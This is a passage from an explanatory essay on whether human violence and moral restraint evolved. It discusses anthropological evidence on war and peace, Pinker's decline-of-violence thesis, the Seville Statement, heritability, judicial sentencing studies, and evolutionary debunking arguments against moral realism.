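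The scores also record whom people killed, which is only indirect evidence of what they thought was right. Among the Kapauku of New Guinea, warriors could kill small boys in an enemy village but were forbidden to injure women and girls, even those who were attacking them. Islamic jurists generally forbade killing women, children and old people, but allowed it if they took up arms. Protection depended on sex under the Kapauku norm and on conduct under the Islamic one, but a count of victims can make the two look alike. People in the same society may also disagree. Researchers found that Turkana herders in Kenya differed widely over whether it was acceptable to kill people of various ages and either sex.

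Societies without a state can also limit violence in war. The Mae Enga of Papua New Guinea spared women, children, the wounded, refugees and members of clans not involved in the war. Their clans regularly exchanged goods and paid each other compensation, so a clan's enemies were also its future partners. European states, by contrast, developed rules to protect civilians but generally did not apply them to peoples they considered uncivilised.

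### Does a universal norm have to be innate?

Suppose every society forbids killing a neighbour without good reason. Some people would infer that the norm is innate. They would argue that societies that have never been in contact cannot have copied the rule from each other, so they must have inherited it from common ancestors.

Garvey, like Prinz, replies that this leaves out a third possibility, that people in different societies invented the same rule because it was a good idea in all of them. In that case, the similarity need not have a genetic basis. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer and the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen argue that certain social arrangements recur because evolved mechanisms make them feel natural. Garvey accepts that this may be true of some rules, but thinks Boyer and Petersen underestimate how much conscious thought goes into making laws.

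A norm's universality is evidence that it is innate only if the norm would be less likely to be universal without an innate basis. We would expect almost every surviving group to ban killing neighbours even if nobody were born with an aversion to killing, because groups without such a ban would tend to break up or adopt one. A feature that recurs everywhere but solves no obvious problem would be better evidence. In 2007, Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues found that people in Australia, Canada, the United States and Britain made similar distinctions between harming someone as a means and harming them as a side effect. Few parents teach that distinction explicitly. But all four are largely English-speaking countries with closely related legal and religious traditions, so a shared culture could explain the agreement.

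The same caution applies to the finding that people judge distant wrongs less harshly. Natural selection could have produced this tendency, as Fessler and colleagues suggest, but people could also learn from experience that local offenders are the ones who can harm them and whose punishment they can influence. Variation doesn't rule out innate tendencies either. People might inherit a tendency to protect members of their group, for example, and learn from others who belongs to it.

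Garvey also questions whether evolved moral mechanisms would have lasted. Fish that live in dark caves often lose their eyes over many generations. Garvey raises the possibility that any mental mechanisms that evolved to detect and punish cheats have similarly weakened, because courts and police now help do both. People who live under effective courts still get furious about murders, which suggests that the feelings remain. But courts do change how people act on those feelings. A man whose brother was murdered may feel much less pressure to kill if a judge will punish the murderer.

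### War and peace as inventions

The anthropologist Margaret Mead argued in 1940 that war is an invention, like writing, cooking or trial by jury. Her main evidence was that some peoples did not have it. According to Mead, men among the Inuit, whom she called Eskimo, sometimes killed each other in quarrels, but the Inuit had no idea of one group organising to fight another. She thought that people who know about war will use it when it seems called for, much as people who know about duelling will fight duels. She also thought that people give up an old custom when they have a better one, as Europeans gave up trial by ordeal, so ending war would require inventing something to replace it.

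In *The evolution of peace*, Glowacki (2024) borrows Mead's phrase and argues that peace is an invention too. A society without war may lack opponents it could fight. About 500 miles of barren coast separated the Copper Inuit, a common example of a peaceful people, from their nearest neighbours. Inuit groups who lived closer to other groups often fought them, with heavy casualties. In Polynesia before European contact, the most peaceful societies had fewer than a thousand people and were more than 100 kilometres from the next island society. Other peaceful peoples, such as the Semai, live beside groups too strong to fight. One Semai man told an anthropologist that his people would drive the Malays off their land if they had weapons.

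This weakens Mead's best example, since some Inuit could have lacked war because of distance rather than because they had never thought of it. Her broader point still holds, because people do learn how and when to fight. But Glowacki thinks that raids need little inventing, since chimpanzees carry them out, while peace needs a good deal of it.

Glowacki defines peace as a relationship in which members of different groups regularly deal with each other, rarely use violence, expect to get along, and have reasons besides fear to behave well. Trade alone does not meet this definition, because people often keep trading with individual members of a group that their own group is fighting. The definition partly explains why Glowacki concludes that peace is recent, since a single deadly raid counts as war but peace requires a lasting and generally friendly relationship. Someone who counted every friendly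 meeting as peace and only prolonged campaigns as war would conclude that peace is much older than war. Glowacki accepts that groups have cooperated for at least 300,000 years, but thinks the conditions for lasting peace came together only in the past 100,000.

### Why peace is difficult to keep

Glowacki argues that in societies without chiefs or armies, a few young men can usually decide for themselves to attack another group. They ambush one or two people and leave, so they are seldom hurt. If they succeed, they may gain status, livestock or captives. The victims' relatives want revenge but often do not know who the attackers were, so they kill any member of the raiders' group. Everyone in that group also can no longer trade safely or use pasture or hunting grounds near the border.

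Raiding is hard to stop because raiders can gain even when their group loses. Suppose ten men from a group of 100 carry out a raid and gain 2 each. Retaliation and lost trade then take 50 from the group, an average of 0.5 per member. Each raider ends up 1.5 ahead, while the other 90 people are each 0.5 behind, and the group as a whole loses 30. If the elders can reliably fine every raider more than 1.5, raiders no longer gain.

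A few reckless people can end a peace that nearly everybody wants. If two neighbouring groups have 50 young men each, and each man has a 1 percent chance of starting a raid in any year, the chance of a year without raids is only 37 percent. The two groups therefore face a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides would be better off cooperating but each is tempted not to. This version is worse because any individual can make the choice for the whole group.

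Glowacki argues that peace has several requirements. People must be able to tolerate strangers, which chimpanzees rarely do. They must also gain from contact. An anthropologist in the Solomon Islands thought truces lasted there because each side badly wanted the other's goods. Both groups also need norms against attacking each other and a way to enforce them on their own members. When about 150 young Daasanach men in Ethiopia planned an attack, members of the older age groups beat the youngest with sticks until they gave it up. Enforced norms also help after an attack, because the victims' group can see that the attacker broke the rules and doesn't have to assume everyone on his side wants war.

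Finally, people need ways to settle disputes before they become feuds. The offender's group may pay livestock or other compensation, but the victim's relatives have to accept it. Among the Kalinga of the Philippines, relatives often took revenge even after payment. Mediators can help the two sides agree on an amount, and ceremonies such as burying weapons let both sides show that they want peace. To prevent a feud, the Curripaco of South America sometimes executed a relative who had killed an outsider. They used violence to enforce a norm against violence, much as in Wrangham's account of executions.

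Such arrangements can be fragile, as they were in southern Ethiopia in 2011. During a drought in August, the Daasanach and the neighbouring Hamar grazed their animals close together, traded and visited each other. At peace meetings, they buried weapons, slaughtered sheep and agreed to punish anyone who broke the peace. A government representative blamed families for honouring men who had killed, and asked women to stop praising them. On 17 September, while the two groups were watering cattle together, a Daasanach man shot a Hamar man dead. The groups separated, and a week later five young Hamar men killed a young Daasanach man in revenge.

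The theory explains well why people who want peace keep fighting, but it may overstate the conflict between raiders and everyone else. Glowacki notes that older men among East African herders often receive a share of stolen livestock, so the people with the authority to stop a raid may profit from it. Raiders themselves do not always benefit. Among the Waorani of Ecuador, the most aggressive warriors did not have more surviving children than other men. In such cases, a peace settlement also has to deal with elders who gain from war, or with young men who value revenge and prestige more than their own long-term interests.

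Outside intervention often breaks cycles of fighting between groups. Contact with states brought many small societies disease, conquest and sometimes a temporary rise in violence, but Glowacki finds that fighting between groups usually fell steeply afterwards. After the Australian government banned raids among the Tiwi, some older people told an anthropologist that they considered the ban a blessing. But the leaders, norms and shared identities that let large groups keep the peace also let them organise much larger wars. Glowacki's theory therefore predicts that growing societies will have fewer raids, but not necessarily fewer deaths.

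### Has violence declined?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the long run. In his account, early states suppressed raids and feuds, and from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries Europeans turned against torture, slavery and cruel punishments. Homicide in western Europe fell from dozens of killings per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about one in the twentieth century. Pinker attributes the decline in violence to trade, governments that punish violence, the growing influence of women, and literacy and reasoning, which helped people see others' points of view.

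Whether the rate of violent death has fallen since prehistory depends heavily on the prehistoric estimate. At the archaeological sites Pinker uses, violence caused an average of about 15 percent of deaths, and he puts the twentieth-century figure at about 3 percent, even including genocides and man-made famines. But if the prehistoric figure was 2 percent, as Gómez and colleagues estimate, there was no decline between prehistory and the twentieth century. Basava reports that historians and archaeologists have also criticised Pinker's figures for past wars as greatly exaggerated and poorly sourced. Other critics point out that some states kept order at home but killed enormous numbers of people in their colonies.

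Death rates in small and large societies are also hard to compare because armies do not grow as fast as populations. Suppose a society of 1,000 people loses ten of them, or 1 percent, in a war. If war deaths rise 1,000-fold when population rises 10,000-fold, a nation of 10 million would lose 10,000 people, or 0.1 percent, even if its citizens were just as ready to fight. Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt found this general pattern in war deaths across different types of society, and concluded that people in small societies are not inherently more violent. A lower risk of being killed is an improvement whatever the reason, as Pinker can reply, but it is weaker evidence that people's attitudes to killing have changed.

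The lack of a world war since 1945 is also weak evidence that such wars have become less likely. If they happened at random about once a century, there would still be about a 45 percent chance of going 80 years without one. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset analysed wars between states since 1823 and found in 2018 that the relative peace since the Second World War would have to last at least another century to be a statistically clear change. Nuclear weapons, trade or international law may have reduced the risk, but the record is too short to show this by itself.

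The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which tracks armed conflict worldwide, counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. But the death rate was far lower than during the Second World War, when it was in the hundreds per 100,000 people worldwide. Organised violence killed about 160,000 people in 2024, or roughly 2 per 100,000. Homicide kills more people than war in most years. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated 458,000 victims in 2021, or 5.8 per 100,000.

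Norms may have changed more clearly than death rates. Rulers in many ancient states boasted about slaughtering their enemies, whereas modern governments usually deny massacres or try to justify them. Basava suggests that this may reflect a change in what people find acceptable more than in how much they kill. Even a government that lies about a massacre has to consider that its audience would condemn the massacre if they knew the truth.

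### When threats recede

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell try to explain why concern for outsiders grows in some periods and shrinks in others. They think that people evolved a capacity to become more or less exclusive depending on their surroundings, rather than a fixed hostility to other groups. Some water fleas similarly grow protective spines only when they detect signs of predators.

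According to Buchanan and Powell, people limit moral concern to their own group when they see signs of the conditions that made strangers dangerous to our ancestors: infectious disease, violent attacks, competition for scarce resources and a lack of institutions that make it safe to cooperate. Where people have good health, enough to eat and reliable laws, they can safely take outsiders' interests seriously. They can then notice, by reasoning, that they have been treating some people badly without justification, and build movements to change this. This concern for outsiders can disappear again if conditions get worse. Politicians can also destroy it with false claims that a minority carries disease or is planning an attack, since a false threat that people believe can have the same effect as a real one.

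The theory fits much of Glowacki's evidence. The Mae Enga spared more of their enemies where trade and compensation made future cooperation likely, and many peoples welcomed the end of raiding once someone else could guarantee their safety. The theory also explains how norms could change within a lifetime, which is too fast for genetic evolution. The Ilongot, for example, gave up headhunting by the 1970s, when many had become Christians and the Philippine government had imposed martial law. It is not clear how much they gave it up because they felt safer and how much because they feared punishment or had come to think it wrong.

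Other evidence fits less well. In Böhm and colleagues' experiments, Nyangatom living near a violent border were no more hostile to outsiders than those living further away, although the theory suggests they should have been. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, during a long and dangerous war with France. Buchanan and Powell could answer that people may become hostile only to the group that seems dangerous, and the French threat gave the British no reason to fear enslaved Africans. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers would have to measure whom people feared before they measured whom people excluded. They would also have to check whether the fear or the exclusion came first, since people who already despise a group are quicker to believe it is a threat.

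## If violence is natural, is it excused or inevitable?

Some people have argued that if natural selection gave humans a readiness to attack in some circumstances, then violence is permissible, nobody can prevent it, or violent people are less to blame. Others argue from the evidence for evolved restraint that restraint is right. Each of these arguments needs a premise that people usually leave out.

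| Argument | Stated premise | Missing premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Violence evolved | Whatever evolved is permissible | Violence is permissible |
| Inevitability | Violence evolved | Nobody can prevent behaviour that evolved | Nobody can prevent violence |
| Reduced blame | Violence evolved | People are less to blame for acts that come from evolved tendencies | Violent people are less to blame |
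| Restraint | Restraint evolved | Whatever evolved is right | Restraint is right |

Adding the missing premise makes each argument valid, so its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Whether anyone should accept the conclusion then depends largely on the added premise. Evidence can test the premise about prevention, which is a factual claim. The other premises are about what is right or who deserves blame, and no discovery about how a trait evolved could by itself establish them.

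### Hume and Moore

The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality would move from describing God or human affairs to saying what people ought to do, without explaining the step. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Ethics* applies this to the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who opposed helping the weak. The argument is that natural selection ensures the survival of the fittest, and a man is starving because he is old, ill and poor, so other people ought not to feed him. Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow without a further claim that being good at surviving makes someone morally better.

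Facts still matter to morality despite Hume's gap. A doctor who learns that a drug is poisonous ought to stop prescribing it, but only because it is wrong to poison patients. Descriptions can also contain value judgements. The philosopher Catherine Wilson (2009), in *Darwinian Morality*, points out that calling something a need, rather than something people appreciate, already implies a value. The word "murder" does too, so an argument that starts from the evolution of murder, unlike one that starts from the evolution of violence, contains a moral judgement.

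G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that good, like yellow, is a simple property that nobody can define by breaking it into parts. Anyone who defines it as some natural property, such as being pleasant or highly evolved, commits what Moore called the naturalistic fallacy. One test of such a definition is to ask whether a thing with that property is good. It is sensible to ask whether a custom that evolved is good, but not whether a bachelor is unmarried, so "good" does not simply mean "evolved".

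The test has a weakness, because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. Goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural property even though the words differ in meaning. According to an article in American Scientist, it is extremely doubtful that Moore's fallacy is a fallacy at all. But this gives little support to equating the good with the evolved, because harmful things such as the smallpox virus also evolved.

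Many people now use "naturalistic fallacy" more loosely, to mean the idea that what is found in nature is good, as Pinker defined it in an interview with UPI (2002). American Scientist accepts that this is a mistake but doubts that many serious thinkers have been tempted to make it. Other people may be more easily tempted. In an experiment reported in *Exploring the Effects of the Naturalistic Fallacy* (Ismail, Martens and colleagues, 2012), participants read either a genetic explanation of why people kill bugs or one based on experience. Those who read the genetic explanation thought killing bugs more morally acceptable, though they did not reliably kill more of them. The effect may be weaker for acts such as killing a person, where people already have firm moral views.

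### Evolved violence and evolved restraint

The arguments for permission and for restraint both fail because they assume that the evolution of a trait counts morally in its favour. If whatever evolved is permissible, people may attack as well as hold back. If whatever evolved is a duty, a man with an evolved urge to hit someone and an evolved reluctance to do it has a duty both to hit and to refrain. Neither assumption gives anyone a reason to prefer peace. Thomas Huxley, a biologist and supporter of Darwin, remarked that thieves and murderers follow nature just as much as philanthropists do.

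Defenders of peace therefore cannot dismiss the evolution of violence as morally irrelevant and then cite the evolution of empathy as proof that peace is right. They could say that restraint is better because violence causes pain and grief. That is a good reason, but it would be just as good if restraint were a recent invention. John Stuart Mill took this approach to natural inclinations. According to Wilson, Mill counted cruelty and the pleasure of dominating others among these inclinations and thought people should firmly repress both. The evolution of restraint may still be useful evidence that people can hold back, which bears on whether violence is inevitable.

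### Evolved traits can depend on circumstances

Tanning is an evolved response to sunlight, but people who stay indoors stay pale. Pinker (1999), in *The Blank Slate, the Noble Savage, and the Ghost in the Machine*, argues that mental adaptations also respond to conditions. People may have an urge to get rid of their rivals, but they can work out that fighting is ruinous and that everyone could gain by disarming. If people evolved to strike first when they feel threatened and nobody will protect them, reliable police and courts could prevent many attacks without changing anyone's genes. Rates of violence have risen and fallen much faster than genes could change.

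Some violence may well always remain, but that is no reason to give up on prevention. Some people will always die on the roads, and speed limits still save lives. Human nature may make some methods of prevention work better than others. Pinker recommends courts, mediation and ways for opponents to back down without losing face, and distrusts attempts to redesign human nature.

### What heritability measures

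Another reason people give for thinking violence inevitable is that aggression is heritable. Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait, within a particular population, that is due to genetic differences. In the simplest case, it is

*G*/(*G* + *E*)

where *G* is the variation due to genes and *E* is the variation due to everything else, including upbringing and chance. Pinker reports that about half the variation in personality traits goes with genes in most studies.

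Suppose that people in a city average 60 on a scale of aggression, and that *G* and *E* are both 50, so heritability is 50 percent. If better courts lower everyone's score by 20 points, the average falls to 40, but heritability remains 50 percent because people still differ from each other as much as before. If the city instead gives all its children a similar upbringing and *E* falls to 10, heritability rises to 83 percent, although aggression has not become any harder to reduce.

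Heritability does not show whether a trait evolved. Humans have two legs because of their genes, but the heritability of leg number is close to zero, because most people with fewer than two have lost one through injury or illness. A tendency to violence that everyone inherited equally would have a heritability of zero. A genetic cause also does not make an outcome inevitable. Phenylketonuria is a genetic disorder that can severely damage the brain, but doctors can largely prevent the damage by starting a baby on a special diet soon after birth.

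### When inability limits a duty

"Ought implies can" is the principle that people have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. It would free people with violent natures from the duty not to kill only if they were unable to refrain, and even a strong urge to kill is not an inability to refrain. The person must have been unable to hold back in that particular situation, however hard they tried, and unable to avoid the situation, for instance by leaving the knife at home. Someone who hits a bystander during an unexpected seizure meets both conditions. A man who waits months to ambush his brother's killer almost certainly does not, since he held back throughout those months.

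Most people get furious at some point and never kill anyone, so human nature does not make it impossible to hold back. Some killers may still have been unable to, but the cause would have to be something more specific, such as a brain injury. Even then, other people could be right to restrain the killer and would still have their own duty not to kill.

No single person can end war, so under the principle that "ought implies can", no single person has a duty to end it. But a person may still have a duty to vote against a war or refuse an order to massacre civilians. Some philosophers reject the principle, arguing that a borrower who has gambled away the money still ought to repay it. If they are right, biology is even less of an excuse for violence.

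### Explaining an act and excusing it

An explanation of violence gives its causes, whereas an excuse gives a reason to blame the violent person less. Pinker points out that people have tried to use many kinds of explanation as excuses, not just biological ones. In the musical *West Side Story*, gang members jokingly blame their behaviour on their drunken fathers and drug-addicted mothers. If having a cause were enough to excuse an act, nobody would be to blame for anything. Some philosophers accept that conclusion because they think nobody deserves blame for acts that ultimately result from causes beyond their control. But their argument applies to all conduct, and it is equally strong whether violence comes from poverty, custom or evolution.

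An ordinary excuse is more specific. It might be that the person did not know the gun was loaded, acted under threat, or could not understand or control what they were doing. Biological evidence can support an excuse of this kind, for example by showing that a tumour had damaged a man's self-control. An evolved desire for revenge does not support such an excuse, because men who do not avenge their brothers presumably have it too.

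In the UPI interview, Pinker argued that we should hold people responsible because doing so deters them and others from doing wrong. On this view, punishing small children or the truly insane is pointless because the threat of punishment would not deter them. Deterrence is a good reason to have punishments, but it does not show that anyone deserves them. Punishing an innocent man could deter people just as well if everyone believed he was guilty.

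### How judges respond to biological explanations

In *The double-edged sword*, Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) tested whether a biological explanation changes the sentence that judges give. In the study, 181 state trial judges from 19 American states read about a hypothetical man, based on a real case in Georgia, who had savagely beaten a shop clerk with a gun during an attempted robbery. Of these judges, 164 gave complete answers about sentencing. All of them read expert evidence that the man was a psychopath and that psychopathy was incurable. Half also read that psychopathy had genetic and neurological causes. Within each half, the defence presented the expert evidence to some judges as a reason for a lighter sentence, and the prosecution presented it to the others as a reason for a heavier one.

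*Psychopaths get a break from biology* (Medical Xpress, 2012) reports that judges who read the biological explanation gave an average of 12.83 years in prison, compared with 13.93 for the rest. Both averages were well above the nine years the judges said they normally gave for this crime. When the defence presented the biological evidence, the share of judges who mentioned any reason for leniency rose from about 30 percent to 66 percent. Yet judges who read that evidence did not rate the man's free will, or his legal or moral responsibility, any lower. In three states, sentences were longer with the biological evidence, though not by a statistically significant amount.

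The lighter sentences therefore do not show that the judges thought biology was an excuse. They may have felt some sympathy for the man while holding him fully responsible, or they may have been inconsistent. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre asked why other conditions with a biological basis, such as drug and alcohol abuse, should not also reduce sentences. About half of all prisoners have antisocial personality disorder, which also has a biological basis, so a consistent policy would shorten many sentences.

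German judges responded differently. In *Neurogenetic evidence in the courtroom* (2015), 372 of them considered a similar case. Those who read a genetic explanation rated the offender as less responsible but gave the same average prison sentence as the others. But when the prosecution presented the genetic evidence, 23 percent ordered him into a secure psychiatric hospital, where he could be held much longer than in prison, compared with about 6 percent otherwise. A biological explanation can make a person seem both less blameworthy and more dangerous, so it does not necessarily help the defendant.

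Both experiments were about what was unusual in one man's genes and brain. If judges heard instead that all humans evolved a capacity for violence, they would have less reason to treat one offender differently from anyone else.

### The Seville Statement

In May 1986, about twenty scholars met in Seville to try to discredit the idea that biology makes war inevitable. The Mexican anthropologist Santiago Genovés, who had helped to draft one of UNESCO's statements against racism, had suggested a similar statement on violence. UNESCO was encouraging at first but then decided that the subject was too "touchy", according to Ramirez (2012), in *Aggressiveness can be psychobiologically milded*. Ramirez, a Spanish psychobiologist, found support from UNESCO's Spanish commission instead.

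The text, which is in culture-of-peace.info's *The Seville Statement*, has five propositions. The signatories called it "scientifically incorrect" to say that:

- humans have inherited a tendency to make war from their animal ancestors
- war or any other violent behaviour is genetically programmed into human nature
- human evolution has favoured aggressive behaviour more than other kinds
- humans have a "violent brain"
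- "instinct" or any other single motivation causes war

The Seville Statement on Violence concluded that biology does not condemn humanity to war, and ended by adapting Margaret Mead's idea that war is an invention. According to culture-of-peace.info, the American Anthropological Association endorsed the Statement in 1986, the American Psychological Association in 1987 and the American Sociological Association in 1991. UNESCO's General Conference adopted it in 1989. By then Federico Mayor, who had signed the Statement, was head of UNESCO.

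The signatories had a moral aim as well as a scientific one. In *The Seville Statement on Violence*, the psychologist David Adams describes a survey of American students that he presented at the Seville meetings. About 40 percent of the students believed that war was part of human nature, and those who did were much less likely to take part in activities for peace. The belief may have discouraged them, or people who campaign for peace may be more willing to reject it. Even if the belief does discourage people, that harm would not show that it is false.

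Pinker accuses the signatories of assuming that an innate tendency to violence would justify it, and of denying the tendency to avoid that conclusion. He calls this the naturalistic fallacy, though concluding that something is false because it would be bad if true is more often called the moralistic fallacy. Some evidence supports the charge. Adams had asked the participants whether scientists knew of any serious biological obstacle to world peace and disarmament, which tied the inquiry to a political goal from the start. He later wrote that, whatever the scientific merit of work by E. O. Wilson and others, its "net effect" was to support the myth that war is part of human nature, though he made clear that this was his own view. *Council endorses Seville Statement on Violence* (Landers, 1987) reports that the psychologists' own scientific board recommended endorsement but said that the document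 did not try to deal with inherited traits in a scholarly way.

A political motive does not make a claim false, however, and some of the Statement's claims are better supported than others. Its conclusion that war is not inevitable is well supported. The Statement also accepts that genes are involved throughout the nervous system and that war is "biologically possible", so Pinker exaggerates when he describes the signatories as rejecting every claim about biological tendencies to violence. But the Statement goes too far in saying that violence is "neither in our evolutionary legacy nor in our genes". It also argues that war must be a product of culture because war has changed so much over time, but an evolved tendency that responds to circumstances could produce the same changes.

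The signatories did not need these stronger claims to argue that peace is possible. Ramirez later wrote, more cautiously, that a biological propensity for aggressiveness, even if humans have one, does not make violence or war inevitable.

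## If moral beliefs evolved, is the belief that violence is wrong undermined?

Evolution does not justify violence, but it may still be a problem for people who condemn it. If the only reason they believe killing is wrong is that this belief helped their ancestors have children, they may have no good reason to think it is true. The problem may affect some beliefs more than others. A member of the clan in the revenge case might believe that killing someone in their own group is wrong, that avenging their brother is right, or that killing an outsider is as wrong as killing a member of the group.

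### Darwin's bees

Darwin gave an early version of the problem when he remarked that if people were reared like hive-bees, they would think it a duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. He compared conscience to the sense of beauty. Different animals admire very different things, and they might also feel bound to behave in very different ways.

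According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked Darwin for making the bees' brutality moral. She thought virtue would not survive if people generally accepted his theory. Darwin replied that he hoped few people's belief in virtue was so fragile. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would look for a milder solution, but Darwin doubted this, because many human societies had killed baby girls.

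The bee example makes it plausible that what a creature feels morally obliged to do depends on how its ancestors lived and reproduced. The bees would feel as sure of their duty as we do of ours, so feeling sure is weak evidence of being right. But the example does not rule out a right answer, since one side could be mistaken. The two sides might not even disagree about basic principles. If a hive would starve unless the females killed their brothers, bees and humans could share the principle of keeping the community alive and apply it to different conditions.

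Sidgwick's objection also has some force, because bees intelligent enough to have a conscience could ask whether they had good reason to follow their instincts, just as a man in the clan can ask whether he ought to avenge his brother.

### The two premises

Dale (2022), in *The evolution of moral belief*, states the general debunking argument with two premises:

- **Causal premise:** natural selection explains our moral beliefs.
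- **Epistemic premise:** natural selection does not track moral truth.

A process tracks the truth if it tends to produce beliefs because they are true. Natural selection probably did this for beliefs about cliffs, because people who misjudged where the edge was were more likely to die. But believing that it was wrong to kill their neighbours could have helped people keep allies and have more children, whether or not the belief was true. Evolutionary debunkers conclude that such moral beliefs are unjustified.

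Probability shows why the cause of a belief matters. When we learn that people believe something, we should change the odds that it is true as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance they would believe it if true) / (chance they would believe it if false)

If selection would have given people a belief 90 percent of the time whether it was true or false, the fact that they hold it is no evidence that it is true. If they reasoned their way to it, and would have reached it 90 percent of the time if it was true but only 30 percent of the time if it was false, the fact that they hold it triples the odds that it is true. This comparison is harder to apply to basic moral claims, because many philosophers think that such claims, if true, could not have been false. The probabilities then have to describe our own uncertainty rather than other ways the world might have been.

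An unjustified belief can still be true, so debunking the belief that killing is wrong would not show that killing is permissible. The claims that killing is permissible and that revenge is right would need justification too. If the general argument succeeds, the brother has no better moral case for killing than for holding back.

### Ruse and Joyce

In *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*, the philosopher Michael Ruse (2009) describes morality as an illusion that our genes have given us to make us cooperate. In his view, people really do feel obligations, but they are wrong to think that those obligations hold regardless of what anyone feels. Ruse thinks selection favoured this mistake because people would soon ignore morality if they thought it was only a matter of feelings.

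One objection is that selection also gave us the ability to notice a speeding train, and the train is real. Ruse replies that morality is more like spiritualism. During the First World War, bereaved families visited spiritualists and heard comforting messages said to come from dead soldiers. Once we know that grief and imagination can produce such messages, we don't need to suppose that the dead were speaking. But we also distrust spiritualists because some of these soldiers turned out to be alive in field hospitals. Nobody has shown moral beliefs to be false in a similar way, so by using this analogy Ruse assumes some of what he needs to prove.

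Ruse also imagines people who evolved to think it a duty to hate their neighbours. They would know that their neighbours hated them and would hit back if attacked, so they would mostly keep the peace. If we could have evolved that morality instead, Ruse argues, we cannot know that ours is the correct one. He thinks that if there were an objective morality, decent people who tried hard enough could discover it, so he concludes that there isn't one. This last step is doubtful, because there could be moral truths that nobody can discover. And since the people in the example still mostly avoid attacking their neighbours, the example is better evidence that love of one's neighbour is an accident of evolution than that restraint is.

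Joyce, who traces conscience to the benefits of cooperation, is more cautious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument using the example of witches. We can explain why people believed in witches without supposing that there were any, so their belief gives us no reason to think that witches existed. If we can likewise explain all moral beliefs without moral facts, we should be agnostic about those facts. On this view, we would not know whether killing a neighbour is wrong or permissible.

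The encyclopedia's objection is that Joyce's argument works only if moral beliefs can be fully explained without moral facts. Some people may think killing is wrong because they understand its effect on the victim, and that effect may be what makes it wrong. If so, an explanation that mentions only reproduction leaves out part of why they believe it. Realists and sceptics disagree about whether there are such cases, so Joyce cannot assume that there are none.

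### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street uses evolution to argue against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) begins with judgements common across cultures. People tend to think they have reason to survive, help their families, return favours, and shun or punish anyone who deliberately harms them. They could have thought they should reward people who harm them, but creatures with that attitude would have left few descendants. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel they should kill other men's children, and the children's mothers might not resent it.

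Street thinks that selection shaped simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, rather than fully formed moral beliefs. On her account, these tendencies influenced the judgements people later made in words. Realists then have to say whether this influence had anything to do with moral truth.

If moral realists say that evolution did not push our moral beliefs toward the truth, those beliefs could be true only by luck, like a boat reaching Bermuda when only the wind and tides steer it. Most of our moral beliefs would then probably be wrong, which Street finds far-fetched.

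If realists say there is a connection between evolution and moral truth, they have to claim that our ancestors had more children because they recognised moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and prefers what she calls the adaptive link account. On that account, moral judgements helped people by linking situations to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. This explanation is simpler, because it does not need any moral truths. It is also clearer, because it is hard to see how noticing an independent moral truth would help someone survive, as noticing a predator does. And it can explain beliefs that many people now reject, such as the belief that outsiders deserve worse treatment.

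In the revenge case, a man who refused to kill members of his group would have kept his allies, and a man known to avenge his brothers would have deterred attacks on his family. Neither explanation requires the man's moral belief to be true. A realist who says that clans believed in a duty of revenge because the duty was real also has to explain why so many of them thought they could fulfill it by killing any member of the killer's clan. Street has more difficulty explaining the belief that killing an outsider is as wrong as killing a member of one's own group, since it would have brought few of these benefits. She could say that people reached it by reflecting on other beliefs that selection had influenced.

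Joyce concludes that moral beliefs are unjustified, but Street does not. She rejects realism and holds that moral truth depends on the attitudes of those who value things, so it is no coincidence that the forces that shaped those attitudes also shaped what is true.

Some realists defend the tracking account. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail. In David Copp's version, moral truths concern the rules that let a society meet its basic needs, including internal harmony and peaceful relations with other societies. Evolution would then have pushed people roughly towards the truth, since groups need such rules to hold together. On his theory, killing a neighbour is normally wrong, and revenge is right only if a code that requires it serves those needs. Killing an outsider is wrong if it threatens peace between societies, though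 perhaps not as wrong as killing a neighbour. Street replies that Copp's theory seems plausible only because evolution shaped our sense of what is plausible.

### Did selection shape these beliefs?

Street admits that the evolutionary part of her argument is speculative. Most philosophers who discuss debunking assume for the sake of argument that evolution shaped our moral beliefs, but Arnon Levy and Yair Levy argue that the evidence is against it. Against Joyce, they point out that brain scans show different moral judgements using different areas of the brain, with no single system for morality. Against Street, they stress how much rules about harm vary. Some societies forbid nearly all harm, while others permit harm to outsiders, women or disabled people. If everyone had inherited the feeling that harm calls for a particular response, we would expect more agreement.

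Dale accepts much of this but defends a weaker causal premise, that selection explains most moral beliefs to a significant extent. He adopts Sripada's Innate Biases Model, in which people inherit a capacity to learn norms, along with likes, aversions and other biases that make some norms more likely to catch on. Street would say that I inherit a sense that I should return favours. On the biases model, I inherit only a warm feeling towards people who do me favours, and culture can turn that feeling into a duty to return them.

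Dale's main example is incest. Unrelated children who grew up together in groups in Israeli kibbutzim almost never married or had sex with members of their own group, even though nobody told them to avoid each other romantically. Perhaps people inherit an aversion to sex with anyone they grew up with, since such people are usually relatives. This aversion could help incest taboos spread, while culture determines whether they cover cousins. Dale says almost every recorded society has some norm against incest, though Thornhill's survey found that explicit taboos were much less common.

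Dale suggests that people may inherit an aversion to harming members of their group and learn from their culture who belongs to it. The model can also explain revenge, because attachment to a brother and anger at his killer would make a duty of revenge easy to learn even if nobody inherited a belief in it. If people learned from their culture to count all of humanity as their group, the inherited aversion to harm could support the belief that killing an outsider is as wrong as killing one of their own.

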